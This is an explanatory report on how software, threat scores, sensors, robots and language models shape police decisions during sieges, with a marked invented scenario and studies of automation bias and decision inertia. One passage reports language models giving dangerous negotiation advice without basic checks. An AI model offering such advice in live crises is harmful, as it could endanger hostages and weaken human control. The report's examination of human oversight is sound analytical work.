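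Kenwood and Antioch show detectors in real use, but neither was a siege. A detector would probably be most useful before a siege, if it gave police a few minutes' warning that someone had carried a gun into a building. Once police have surrounded the stronghold, they usually know or assume that the person inside is armed. An alarm might still help if it revealed a second gunman or showed which window the first one was at.

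### Fresno's threat scores

By February 2015 police in Fresno, California, had begun a free 18-month trial of a threat-scoring program called Beware, according to The Washington Times (2016). Its maker, Intrado, bought billions of pieces of commercial data of the kind credit agencies hold and added arrest records from police databases. ABC30's *Fresno police scanning social media to assess threat* describes how police could look up an address and see within seconds who lived there. The program gave each person a numerical score and a green, yellow or red rating. It also rated addresses and could search social media.

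Intrado did not disclose how it calculated the scores, so nobody outside the company could tell how much an old conviction counted compared with an angry post.

Fresno's police used the program Beware on real emergency calls. Nextgov's *How Police Departments Can Evaluate Threats by Using an Algorithm* (2016) quotes a Washington Post account of one call, in which a man was threatening his former girlfriend. While officers drove to the scene, an operator at headquarters looked him up. He had a firearm conviction and gang associations, and the program rated him red. The conviction would have been more useful to the officers than the colour, since they could ask how old it was and what he had done.

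The police chief, Jerry Dyer, thought critics exaggerated the danger. In *The new way police are surveilling you* (2016), he said that the scores did not trigger any particular response and that officers on the street never saw them. Operators used them to help decide whose background to check further. An operator could therefore filter out a bad score, but a red rating might also have led the operator to search harder for damaging information about that person than about others.

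A city councillor asked for his own rating, according to ABA Journal's *This high-tech police department trawls social media, license plates*. The software did not rate him a threat, but it rated his home yellow, possibly because of someone who used to live there. He complained that officers would treat whoever came out of the house as "the yellow guy".

The police stopped using the colour ratings in January 2016 after a public backlash, KVPR reported in *Fresno PD Drops Color-Coded Threat Assessments* (2016). Dyer still wanted the software and asked the council for a five-year, $132,000 contract. The council rejected it on 31 March, according to its record (City of Fresno, 2016). The vote was 5–0, and Government Technology reported that councillors shared the concerns of a local faith group, Faith in Community.

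Neither Intrado nor the police seem to have published figures on how often a red rating was right. They could have measured this without revealing the formula. Police could have stored the rating for every call, hidden it from everyone involved in the response, and compared it afterwards with what officers found. They would first have had to decide what counted as dangerous, because a score might predict fairly well who owns a gun but poorly who will shoot a hostage.

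### What a threat score is worth in a siege

Even a reasonably accurate score can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 10% of the people police look up are dangerous. An invented score has a sensitivity of 70%, meaning that it flags 70% of dangerous people, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it correctly leaves 80% of the others unflagged. For 1,000 people, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
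|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 people with a flag, 70 are dangerous, or 28%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 28%

The flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to 28%, but an officer who treats every flagged person as dangerous will still be wrong 72% of the time. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence should outweigh it, makes this mistake more likely.

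The base rate of danger is much higher in a siege, since the person has already threatened someone or refused to come out. If half of such people are dangerous, someone flagged by the same score has a 78% chance of being dangerous, and someone without a flag still has a 27% chance, compared with 4% in the table. A commander should therefore not rely on a green rating as evidence that a hostage-taker is safe.

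These figures apply only if the score works as well in sieges as on ordinary calls, which can't be taken for granted, and if it gives the commander new information. A commander may already think a man is dangerous because of his firearm conviction. If the software rated the man red because of the same conviction, a commander who treats the rating as further evidence is counting the conviction twice.

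### What a database of past sieges can support

Software that predicts how a siege will end needs data on past sieges. The FBI keeps a database of hostage and barricade incidents based on reports from police forces. Such incidents are uncommon even in a large city. Seattle's negotiators resolved 21 in 1993 and 32 in 1994, according to UpCounsel, a legal services website. At that rate, one city would need nearly 40 years to collect 1,000 cases.

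Broad questions need fewer cases than narrow ones. Suppose a database contains 40 sieges with a single hostage, and 36 of them (90%) ended without a death. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 77% to 96%. A police force could use this estimate in training, or to question a commander's instinct that such sieges nearly always end badly.

Predicting the outcome of one siege is much harder, because few past sieges closely resemble it. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the captor claims to have a bomb and whether a hostage is ill, can combine in 1,024 ways. Even a database of 2,000 sieges would average fewer than two per combination. A statistical model works around this shortage by assuming, for example, that a bomb threat adds the same risk whether or not the captor is talking. Such assumptions may be least accurate in the unusual sieges where a commander most wants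 help.

Selective reporting could bias the results in either direction. Suppose 180 of 200 sieges (90%) end peacefully. If police forces report every violent ending but only half of the peaceful ones, the database will show 82% ending peacefully. If they report 90% of the peaceful endings but only half of the violent ones, it will show 94%. Adding more cases collected in the same way would not correct either figure.

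A database also cannot easily show whether police should have gone in. More people may die in sieges that end with an entry, but police often enter because the captor has started hurting people. A database would record the Lindt Café siege as ending with an entry and three deaths, although Monis shot Tori Johnson before the officers went in, and that shooting prompted the entry. A simple comparison could wrongly attribute Johnson's death to the entry.

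The length of a siege matters too. If ten hours have passed and no hostages have been released, a commander needs to know how other sieges that reached that point ended. Outcome figures for all sieges could be misleadingly reassuring if most sieges end within a few hours.

### Language models in training and in live negotiation

Language models already play the other person in some training simulations. *Adaptive De-escalation Trainer* (Sridhar, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for police and its pilot test. The program retrieves material about the scenario to keep the model's replies consistent with it. Speech software then reads each reply aloud, changing the tone according to keywords the officer has used. The researchers were interested in whether the conversation made sense, the emotion seemed realistic, and the replies came quickly enough.

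*DeEscalWild* (2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, for de-escalation training with small language models. *Sim911* (2024) is about using a language model to simulate calls for trainee 911 dispatchers.

A mistake in a simulation harms nobody directly, and an instructor can pause the exercise to discuss it. But trainees may learn something false. An officer who finds that certain words calm the simulated person may expect them to calm a real one. Even a friendly remark can backfire, as in Woosnam's example of the man with four children.

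To give live advice, the software would have to follow the conversation, perhaps through an automatic transcript, and suggest a question or warn that the captor was becoming more agitated. Companies already sell equipment that transcribes a negotiator's calls as they happen, but a transcript only informs the negotiator. A model that performs well in training simulations may still give poor live advice, because the designers of a simulation largely control how the captor reacts.

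The closest research on advice comes from negotiations in armed conflicts. Ma, Su and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced negotiators who work in conflict zones for *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024). The negotiators wanted help analysing cases and thinking of new ideas, but worried about confidentiality and bias in the models. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024) also concerns tools for analysing the context of such negotiations.

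Police negotiators could use this kind of help between calls, for instance to list every demand in several hours of transcripts. Confidentiality would matter at least as much to them, because a siege log may contain a hostage's medical details and the plan for an entry.

Software has done worse in tests of its advice on what to do. In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) gave six leading language models prompts based on real situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two five-person teams from their conflict resolution institute rated each answer on ten dimensions. Freeman and Bussemaker concluded that all the major models gave dangerous advice without the basic checks a human mediator would consider essential.

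The test used only three situations, none of them a police siege, and the judges all came from one organisation. The models date from June 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. The missing checks would still matter in a siege, because an adviser who doesn't ask whether the captor has released anyone could recommend patience when there is no sign that it is working. Newer models might do better with instructions to ask questions first, but police would need to test this on siege negotiations before relying on it.

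The Lindt Café siege would have been difficult for any such program. Monis made his hostages speak for him, so software that measured emotion in the caller's voice would have measured the hostages' emotion instead of his.

A safer use of the software would be to count Dr Brown's measures of progress, such as hostages released, from the log and show the entries used for each count. The negotiators would then decide what the numbers meant.

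### Advice to go in

There is no known case of software advising police to launch an assault during a siege. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because police rarely publish what commanders saw on their screens. Much of what the public knows about the Lindt Café logs, for instance, came out only through the inquest.

To give such advice sensibly, a program would have to compare the harm likely if police go in now with the harm likely if they wait. Past sieges are a poor guide because each shows the result of only one choice. A program trained on the Bakersfield siege would have data showing that the hostages survived the FBI's entry, but none showing what would have happened if the FBI had waited longer.

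## Which decisions go to software and which stay with officers

Commanders make dozens of smaller decisions before they order an entry, and software already makes or shapes some of them. A program may handle most of one part of a decision and none of the rest, so it helps to look at the parts separately.

### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It divides them into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a drone can send pictures of the stronghold all night while officers work out what the pictures mean and what to do.

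An older scale by Sheridan and William Verplank describes degrees of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists every option, at level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells anyone afterwards.

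Two of these steps are easy to overlook in a command centre. One is the step from level 5 to level 6. An officer can stop the computer at either level, but if she is busy on the telephone and doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. The other is the step from level 2 to level 3, after which the officer still chooses, but only from the options that the program kept.

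The trade publication EE World reports that David Kaber, of North Carolina State University, listed several complaints about scales of this kind, including that their levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". If a dispatch system assigns cars at level 6, an investigator can't tell from the level whether to question the dispatcher who failed to veto a bad assignment or the manager who chose that setting.

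### Eight decisions in a siege

The table applies the scheme to a siege. The times are rough estimates, and the person who confirms each decision varies between countries.

| Decision | What software does now | Who confirms | Time to check | Can police reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the first units | Proposes units, or assigns them automatically | Dispatcher, or nobody | Seconds | Yes, by radio |
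| Placing the cordon | Shows maps and vehicle positions; programs that plan interceptions are still in research | Supervisor at the scene, then the tactical commander | A few minutes | Yes, unless someone has already slipped out |
| Routing calls | Connects calls automatically; some American pilots also sort non-emergency calls | Often nobody | None | Staff can transfer a call if they notice the mistake |
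| Evacuating neighbours | Can list addresses and send warnings to phones in a chosen area | Tactical commander | Minutes | Not easily, once people are in the street |
| Choosing a negotiation offer | Can transcribe calls; language models appear mainly in training and research | Negotiation coordinator, and a commander for larger offers | Minutes to hours | Only at a cost in trust |
| Cutting power | No known advice to police; the electricity company may use software to operate the switch | A commander, then the company | Minutes to hours | The power, yes; the captor's reaction, no |
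| Starting an emergency action | Supplies sound, video and logs; no known case of a recommendation | The commander with authority over the entry | Seconds | Hardly, once officers are inside |
| Firing a shot | No known role in choosing to fire | The officer who fires | A second or less | No |

The last two columns belong together, because a decision that police can reverse gives them more time to find a mistake. A person can correct a decision after making it only if:

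time to notice the mistake + time to judge it + time to stop the action < time until the harm occurs

Checking an order to send in an entry team is useful only before the order is given, because the team may be through the door five seconds later. A dispatcher who approves the wrong car has more time. If the car is six minutes away and she needs one minute to notice the mistake, think and use the radio, she can correct it with five minutes to spare.

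Cutting the power is harder to classify. The power company can restore the supply, but a hostage's phone battery may run out in the meantime, as one did in Bakersfield. The captor may also take sudden darkness for the start of an assault.

British police already divide decisions among people in a similar way. Under the College of Policing guidance, the commander of a group of armed officers decides within an agreed level of responsibility and, if there is time, seeks approval before changing tactics. Before commanding a real operation, commanders must have observed the full range of tactics they could authorise, so that they know how each works and what can go wrong. A police force could likewise require commanders to observe a recommendation tool in exercises, including when it fails, before they use it in a real operation.

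### An invented siege, minute by minute

In this example, a man with a shotgun holds two people in a first-floor flat above a bakery. The police have more software than any force has reported using in one siege.

At 7.02 p.m. a neighbour reports the gun. The dispatch program proposes two armed cars, and the dispatcher approves them in three seconds without looking at the map, because she has another call waiting. In practice, the program has chosen the cars. This does little harm, since she can redirect them for the next six minutes.

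At 7.05 a tenant on the top floor calls the routine police line to complain that someone has been dragging gas bottles up the stairs. An automated phone agent classifies the call as a nuisance complaint and puts the tenant in a queue. No officer approved that decision, and nobody in the command centre knows about it.

At 7.09 the first supervisor at the scene opens a planning tool, which has compared several hundred cordons and shows him the best three. After two minutes he rejects the quickest, because it would put an officer in view of the flat, and picks another. He has judged well, but none of the three plans covers an alley that opened behind the bakery last year, because the alley is missing from the tool's map. The tool decided to leave the alley open when it showed him only those three plans.

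At 7.15 the tactical commander has to decide whom to evacuate. The software has drawn a circle with a 100-metre radius, a distance somebody in a planning office chose two years ago, and listed the 64 homes inside it. She has one minute before she must brief the armed officers, and she approves the list. She could have typed in another distance, but she saw nothing on the screen that gave her a reason to.

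At 7.31 a call taker finally speaks to the tenant, and the commander learns about the gas bottles. She doubles the radius, which quadruples the area. Officers start knocking on the extra doors 16 minutes later than they could have.

At 7.50 a language model suggests that the negotiator offer the man food, a phone charger or a call from his brother. She heard his voice harden when she mentioned his brother, so she drops that idea and asks the coordinator about food. The model's list remains a proposal because she has ten minutes to decide, has information the model lacks, and is free to think of a fourth offer.

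At 9.12 there is a bang. A sound detector puts "gunshot, 84%" on every screen, and the display automatically replaces the camera feed, which might show the hostages, with the approved plan for an emergency action. The trigger for that plan is the death or serious injury of a hostage, which the sound detector cannot detect. The forward commander has about ten seconds to decide, and replaying the sound would take 20. The entry team can see the same message and is waiting for his order.

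The display makes going in look like the obvious choice, although nobody programmed the computer to order an entry. The commander would need evidence to reject that choice but has no time to look for any. If he approves the entry, the decision log will record a time-stamped order from a human commander.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, discuss "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of worries about autonomous weapons. Its two premises are that using force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a button because a computer indicated it, without understanding the situation, does not have enough control. Madison and colleagues warn that programs that only make recommendations can also weaken control, by leaving commanders to supervise output they don't understand well enough to challenge.

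Madison and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is still imprecise, and countries disagree about what it requires. A siege also differs from a battle. But the forward commander at 9.12 would fail the button test under almost any interpretation, even if he satisfied a legal rule requiring human oversight.

Some remedies are simple. The display could keep the camera feed visible and put "no known injury" beside the alarm. Police could also adopt an army practice that Madison and colleagues describe, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent at briefings so that misunderstandings come out before they act. A team leader who replied "one bang, no known casualty, confirm go?" would add perhaps three seconds and might prevent a mistaken entry.

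### Applying a trigger by officer or by software

A written trigger for forced entry, such as the death or serious injury of a hostage, is a rule that senior officers set in advance. Since they have already made the main decision, it is reasonable to ask whether a computer could apply the rule instead of the officer at the forward post.

A computer would be faster than an officer and would treat the same signal the same way at any hour. Officers get tired, and two of them may interpret the same noise differently. At the Lindt Café, the forward commander spent ten minutes trying to establish what a gunshot meant.

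However, a computer could not apply that trigger as written. A microphone can detect a bang, but not whether a hostage is seriously hurt. To automate the rule, police would have to replace it with something a sensor can measure, such as a sound that the detector rates above 90% for gunfire. This would be a different policy, because it would send officers in after a shot into the ceiling and keep them outside during a stabbing. A captor who learned the rule could also make officers enter by playing a recording of gunfire.

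An officer can use facts that nobody thought to include in the rule. For example, the hostages may have been running when the gun went off, or the negotiator may have heard someone laugh a second later. The officer may misread these facts, but they would not affect the program's output unless somebody had designed it to use them.

Both versions of the rule also depend on how sure the police must be before they act. Let p be the probability that the captor has begun to kill hostages. Suppose that, if he has, an immediate entry saves two lives on average, and that a needless entry costs half a life on average. Going in is then better when:

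2p > 0.5 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is above 20%. If the police suspect a bomb and think a needless entry would kill one person on average, the threshold rises to 33%. These numbers are invented, and in a real siege they would be guesses. Officers make this comparison without writing it down, but to use a program, somebody would have to choose the figures. An inquest could then at least examine them, although a figure on a screen can look more certain than the guess behind it.

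Software seems well suited to watching for events that might meet the trigger and immediately showing the commander the sound, the picture and any witness report together. Using it this way might shorten a delay like the one in Sydney without letting software decide whether to go in.

### The Dallas robot

The case people most often raise in this debate involved very little automation. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and then held out in a community college. After hours of negotiation, police attached a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and detonated it within a few feet of him, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that American police had never before used a robot to kill someone.

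People made every choice. The police chief, David Brown, asked his team for an idea, and they improvised one in "15, 20 minutes", as he put it in DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). He asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, which he said was the extent of his guidance. An operator controlled the robot remotely. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018), Brown said he made the decision himself, because the negotiations had failed. None of these accounts mentions software that recommended anything, so the choice to kill was at level 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

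The robot still changed the decision by adding an option. Without it, Brown could have waited or sent officers towards a man who had already killed five of their colleagues and was telling negotiators he wanted to kill more. Brown said the police "saw no other option". But the gunman had no known hostages, which would usually strengthen the case for waiting. Two students were hiding in the building during the standoff. DW does not report how close they were to the explosion, but their presence shows that a commander may approve a bomb without knowing who else is in the building.

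British rules would make such improvisation difficult, because a commander must have observed a tactic before authorising it and is unlikely to have observed one that officers invented 20 minutes earlier.

A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. KERA News reported at the time that the authorities had withheld evidence, including the ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations. Outsiders therefore could not check Brown's main reason for acting, that negotiations had failed.

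### San Francisco's dispute

Six years later, San Francisco debated whether to permit something similar in advance. A 2021 California law requires police to get local approval for military-style equipment, including remotely controlled robots. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy letting police use a robot to deliver an explosive charge in extreme circumstances. Only the police chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise such use, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots.

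The department classed the explosive charge as an intermediate use of force, or as a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. This is odd because a commander has to authorise the charge before anyone knows which category will apply.

The policy lasted a week. After protests, the supervisors banned lethal robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). Dean Preston, a supervisor who had opposed the policy from the start, said the public had not had enough time to comment. Other officials replied that nothing substantive had changed since the first vote. The Associated Press called the second vote unanimous, while the ACLU of Northern California reported it as 8–3, with five supervisors changing sides, in *Lessons from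 San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate*. The two organizations may have been counting different votes. Across the bay, Oakland's police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

In 2026, the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still contained the ban: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Operators must complete a six-week FBI course, and the department must log every use. The ban restricts how robots are used more than what they carry, since a robot can still carry a water-filled tube, fired with a shotgun shell, to break open a suspected bomb.

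The San Francisco Police Department used small throwable robots seven times in 2025 to find suspects during high-risk operations and searches, and used its other robots only in training, according to its *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved that report and the continued use of the equipment by 11 votes to 0 on 30 June 2026, according to its *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026).

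Police use drones far more often. San Francisco's police deployed them about 1,122 times between January and August 2025, including for training, which is four to five times a day. Khalid (2026) reported in *OPD wants to expand drone use* that Oakland's police used drones on 170 occasions in 2025, up from 145 the year before, and want to send them to emergency calls ahead of officers.

Campaigners fear that police will arm these drones. Guariglia (2026) wrote *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He argued that the limits on arming police drones come more from manufacturers' own commitments than from law, and that those commitments may weaken. He cited Adam Bry, who runs the drone maker Skydio. According to Homeland Security Newswire, which republished the article, Bry said it was "ultimately misguided" for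 a company to ban customers from particular uses. Bry had been asked about the military, so his answer doesn't show that Skydio plans to arm police drones. But Guariglia is right that a company can change its policy faster than a legislature can pass a law. In November he was still pressing for legislation in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026).

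An officer firing a drone's weapon by remote control would still choose the target, as officers did in Dallas. Whether to allow armed drones is therefore a separate question from how much software should decide.

### How much discretion software should have

Sampson's *Should police AI have discretion?* sets out arguments on both sides. It begins with Lord Scarman's report on the 1981 Brixton disorders in London. Scarman called discretion "the art of suiting action to circumstance". Sampson is a former British commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, and a non-executive director of Facewatch, a facial recognition company.

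One argument for giving software more discretion is that it can compare far more variables than an officer can, and faster. Sampson also asks whether police who have spent public money on a system have a duty to get as much from it as they can. Software might predict the effects of a planned action, suggest alternatives, and help a commander check that the action is proportionate. It might also reveal bias across a police force before that bias becomes policy. This last point carries some weight because Scarman was writing about street searches, where officers had used their discretion unequally across racial groups.

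The argument about public money is weaker in a siege. It gives police a reason to use a system for whatever it does well, but there is no evidence that a system makes better decisions about forced entries than a commander does. The argument about alternatives is stronger. A program that reminded the supervisor at the bakery to look for exits missing from the map would have given him more options, whereas the planning tool left him with fewer.

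Sampson objects to more discretion because people would find it difficult to complain about a decision that software helped to make, and because police might blame the computer. He also distinguishes between allocating officers to incidents, which he does not count as a discretionary use of power, and using powers against people. This distinction protects people whom police might search or shoot. But deciding which incident comes first can also lead to a death, even if no one uses force, so the distinction does less for someone like Sydney Hawke, who waited almost 19 hours for police to arrive.

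A better guide to which decisions software can make might be whether police can reverse them and learn from the results. Dispatchers send thousands of cars, so a police force can measure how often a program chooses badly and correct the program. The force can then give it some freedom, provided staff can override it. Forced entries are irreversible, and past sieges provide so little data about them that a police force would struggle to show that a program had learned the right lessons.

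Sampson's other worry, that officers will lose their skills, applies even if software takes only the easy decisions. The College of Policing requires commanders to perform their roles regularly to stay competent. If a program placed every cordon and planned every evacuation, a commander might get little practice before she had to decide whether to order an entry. Police would then need more exercises in which officers do this work themselves, which would use up some of the time the software had saved.

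## How people act on computer advice under pressure

Police can reserve every important decision for an officer and still get a bad result if the officer accepts wrong advice or ignores good advice. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) call it "appropriate reliance" when officers neither stubbornly reject a computer's recommendations nor complacently accept them. This is difficult because officers have to know which recommendations to reject.

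### When rejecting advice helps

Suppose a tool chooses between two options and picks the better one 90% of the time. An officer who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time. Now suppose she sometimes overrules it. Let w be the share of its wrong recommendations that she rejects, and r the share of its right ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation leads her to the right choice, so the share of decisions she gets right is:

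0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × w

If a tool is right 90% of the time, an officer who can overrule it will do better than the tool only if the share of its mistakes she corrects is more than nine times the share of its good recommendations she overrules. An officer who corrects half of its mistakes will do worse than the tool if she overrules more than about one in 18 of its good recommendations. She can be less selective with a poorer tool. If the tool is right 60% of the time, the first share only has to be more than one and a half times the second.

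The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a siege commander would not, since a needless forced entry may be far worse than a short delay. Using the formula also requires knowing afterwards which recommendations were right, which is rarely possible after a forced entry.

### Advice that officers already agree with

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers an online task much like the one van Droffelaar's interception program is meant for. The task covered a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, though some officers did not finish all three. For each crime, they looked at a map and chose one of two places to go to block the offender's escape. A mock AI system, based on one from the Dutch police, recommended one of the places.

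The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place they would naturally choose. In the robbery it was the one near the motorway, because officers said such robbers almost always flee in fast cars. The experiment then varied at random whether the system recommended the natural choice or the other one, and whether it gave a reason. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7, with these average results:

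| Recommendation | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted matching advice more, by about 0.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Giving a reason had no statistically significant effect on trust. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following a recommendation, although the margin of error ranged from almost no increase to about 60%.

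Selten and colleagues concluded that officers were prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what supports their existing views, and that automation bias seemed less of a problem than in other fields. The conclusion about confirmation bias is well supported, but the one about automation bias is weaker because neither location was the correct answer, so the experiment could not show anyone following wrong advice. The officers also encountered the system at most three times, and the researchers note that automation bias mainly appears where people have long used very reliable systems. Their analysis excluded a group that had received no recommendation, so the results do not show how many officers changed their minds because of the advice. Even the unwelcome advice scored above the middle of the scale.

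The officers surveyed were also under much less pressure than commanders in a siege, because no colleagues were arguing with them and nobody's life depended on their answers. But if commanders react in the same way, a human check will be weakest when the commander and the software make the same mistake. At the Lindt Café, Murdoch did not believe that Monis would harm the hostages, so he would probably have found a program that rated Monis as low risk more convincing than one that rated Monis as dangerous.

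### The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A randomised trial in Copenhagen tested computer advice on real emergency calls (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). A program analysed the audio of calls and estimated, second by second, how likely it was that the patient's heart had stopped. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the program randomly either showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or hid it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

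The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the program had flagged. Dispatchers who could see the alert recognised 296 out of 318 (93.1%). Those who could not see it recognised 304 out of 336 (90.5%), and a difference this small could easily be chance. The alert did not speed up recognition either. Dispatchers who could see it recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who could not. Dispatchers who saw the alert seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were satisfied themselves.

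The program nevertheless detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, 85% compared with 77.5% over all the calls it processed. A police force that bought a similar tool because of its detection rate might therefore see no change in what its staff did.

One explanation is the low base rate. Fewer than 1% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest, and 82% of the alerts in the group that could see them were false, so a dispatcher who ignored an alert was usually right. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each extra cardiac arrest recognised. An ambulance service might accept that, since it would have added only 2.7% to the number of ambulances sent, but no police force would accept 28 needless forced entries for each necessary one.

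Another possible explanation is that the program gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. The trial did not test whether giving reasons would have helped.

The trial also does not rule out a useful benefit from the alert. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests in the analysis, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 7 points better, and a 7-point improvement would matter a great deal to patients.

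Copenhagen's dispatchers also had advantages that a siege commander lacks. They take many calls, so they can get used to how the program behaves, and a national register later shows which patients had a cardiac arrest. Callers want the dispatcher to understand them, whereas a hostage-taker may be trying to mislead the police.

### Tools that usually work

People who rely on a tool that is nearly always right may be poorly prepared for its failures. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied controllers whose software helped them spot aircraft on conflicting paths. With reliable software, the controllers found conflicts better and sooner than by hand. With imperfect software, they performed significantly worse. There was weak evidence that software that missed conflicts harmed performance more than software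 that raised false alarms.

This is closer to command work than the Dutch survey in that controllers watch a changing situation and have to act in time. But they do it every day, on screens that show nearly everything they need, whereas a forward commander may be directing his first real siege from a building with no view of the stronghold.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two ways a tool can fail for the first time after a long run of success. It can give wrong advice, which people may follow because of automation bias, or it can give no advice when it should, which people may miss because they have become complacent and stopped checking for themselves. In a siege, a sound detector might label a slammed door as a gunshot. It might also give no alert when the captor stabs someone, and an officer who has come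 to rely on it may assume that nothing has happened. The second mistake is harder to catch because nothing appears on the screen to question.

### Decision inertia

Besides making the wrong choice, commanders can fail to choose at all. Laurence Alison and Nicola Power, psychologists who study emergency commanders, call this decision inertia. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* (Power and Alison, 2019) describes commanders who repeatedly assess the situation, think of options and weigh them up, although no useful new information is coming in. They may continue until they have lost the chance to act. Decision inertia differs from avoiding a decision because the commander is working hard to decide and knows that delay is dangerous. It is most likely when every option looks bad.

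*How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (University of Liverpool, 2019) uses the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, as one of its examples. Commanders took too long to tell residents to leave, but they were also slow to realise that the fire was out of control, so the delay was not purely decision inertia. A commander who has misread the situation needs better information, but one who is stuck between two bad options may only use it to keep deliberating.

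In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015) used a two-day simulated disaster to look for the conditions that produce inertia. The 194 participants came from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military. The researchers analysed who communicated with whom and about what, and five experts identified the turning points. Agencies talked to each other less when a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked a clear overall goal. Instead of acting, their staff looked for more information, much of it redundant, within their own organisations.

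For most of the night, nobody had set a time for answering the demand about the lights at the Lindt Café, and it was unclear who should decide or whether a small concession served the police's aims. But a deadline alone did not produce a quick answer. After a hostage gave a 15-minute warning, Jenkins took 47 minutes to authorise an offer. Much of the earlier delay came from poor handovers rather than from officers thinking for too long.

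Power and Alison (2017), in *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, interviewed 31 experienced British commanders, 12 of them from the police, about real incidents, because simulations cannot reproduce a commander's fear of what may happen to them afterwards. The interviews averaged 99 minutes. Each commander chose a difficult past decision to discuss, and four of the incidents involved firearms or hostage negotiation.

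The commanders wanted to save lives but also to avoid making things worse, and they imagined bad consequences both for acting and for waiting. These ranged from immediate injuries to officers or the public to scrutiny years later. One police commander spoke of "years of people unpicking" a single decision in comfortable offices. Another admitted that worrying about what would happen if things went wrong sometimes delayed decisions, even when the worries had little to do with public safety.

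The interviews cannot show how common inertia is, partly because Power and Alison asked for especially difficult cases and deliberately did not count how many commanders mentioned each problem. Many commanders also described how they overcame inertia by drawing on their experience and on the knowledge that the decision was their responsibility.

### Whether a recommendation would end the delay

A recommendation might help a commander who is stuck on a decision by offering a definite proposal. If a program displayed "approve the planned entry by 9 p.m. unless a hostage has come out", the commander could accept or dispute the option, the deadline and the condition. Existing guidance does not always give commanders that clarity. Nicola Power argues that the joint decision model for multi-agency incidents delays decisions because its two main goals, saving life and reducing harm, conflict.

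However, the interviews also give reasons to expect more delay. Commanders found it hard to decide when they disagreed with an adviser they trusted, because this made them doubt their own judgement. A commander who trusts a program could have the same difficulty when she thinks its recommendation is wrong. She may also worry about explaining to an inquest why she overruled it. And a recommendation from an official system may carry more authority than its wording justifies, as the commissioner's email did at the Lindt Café.

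Advisers whose reliability was uncertain distracted commanders more than advisers they distrusted, because commanders knew not to rely on the distrusted ones. A new recommendation tool's reliability would probably also be uncertain at first. A commander who has never seen the tool fail, and does not know how often it does, would have to decide how far to trust it while also assessing the siege.

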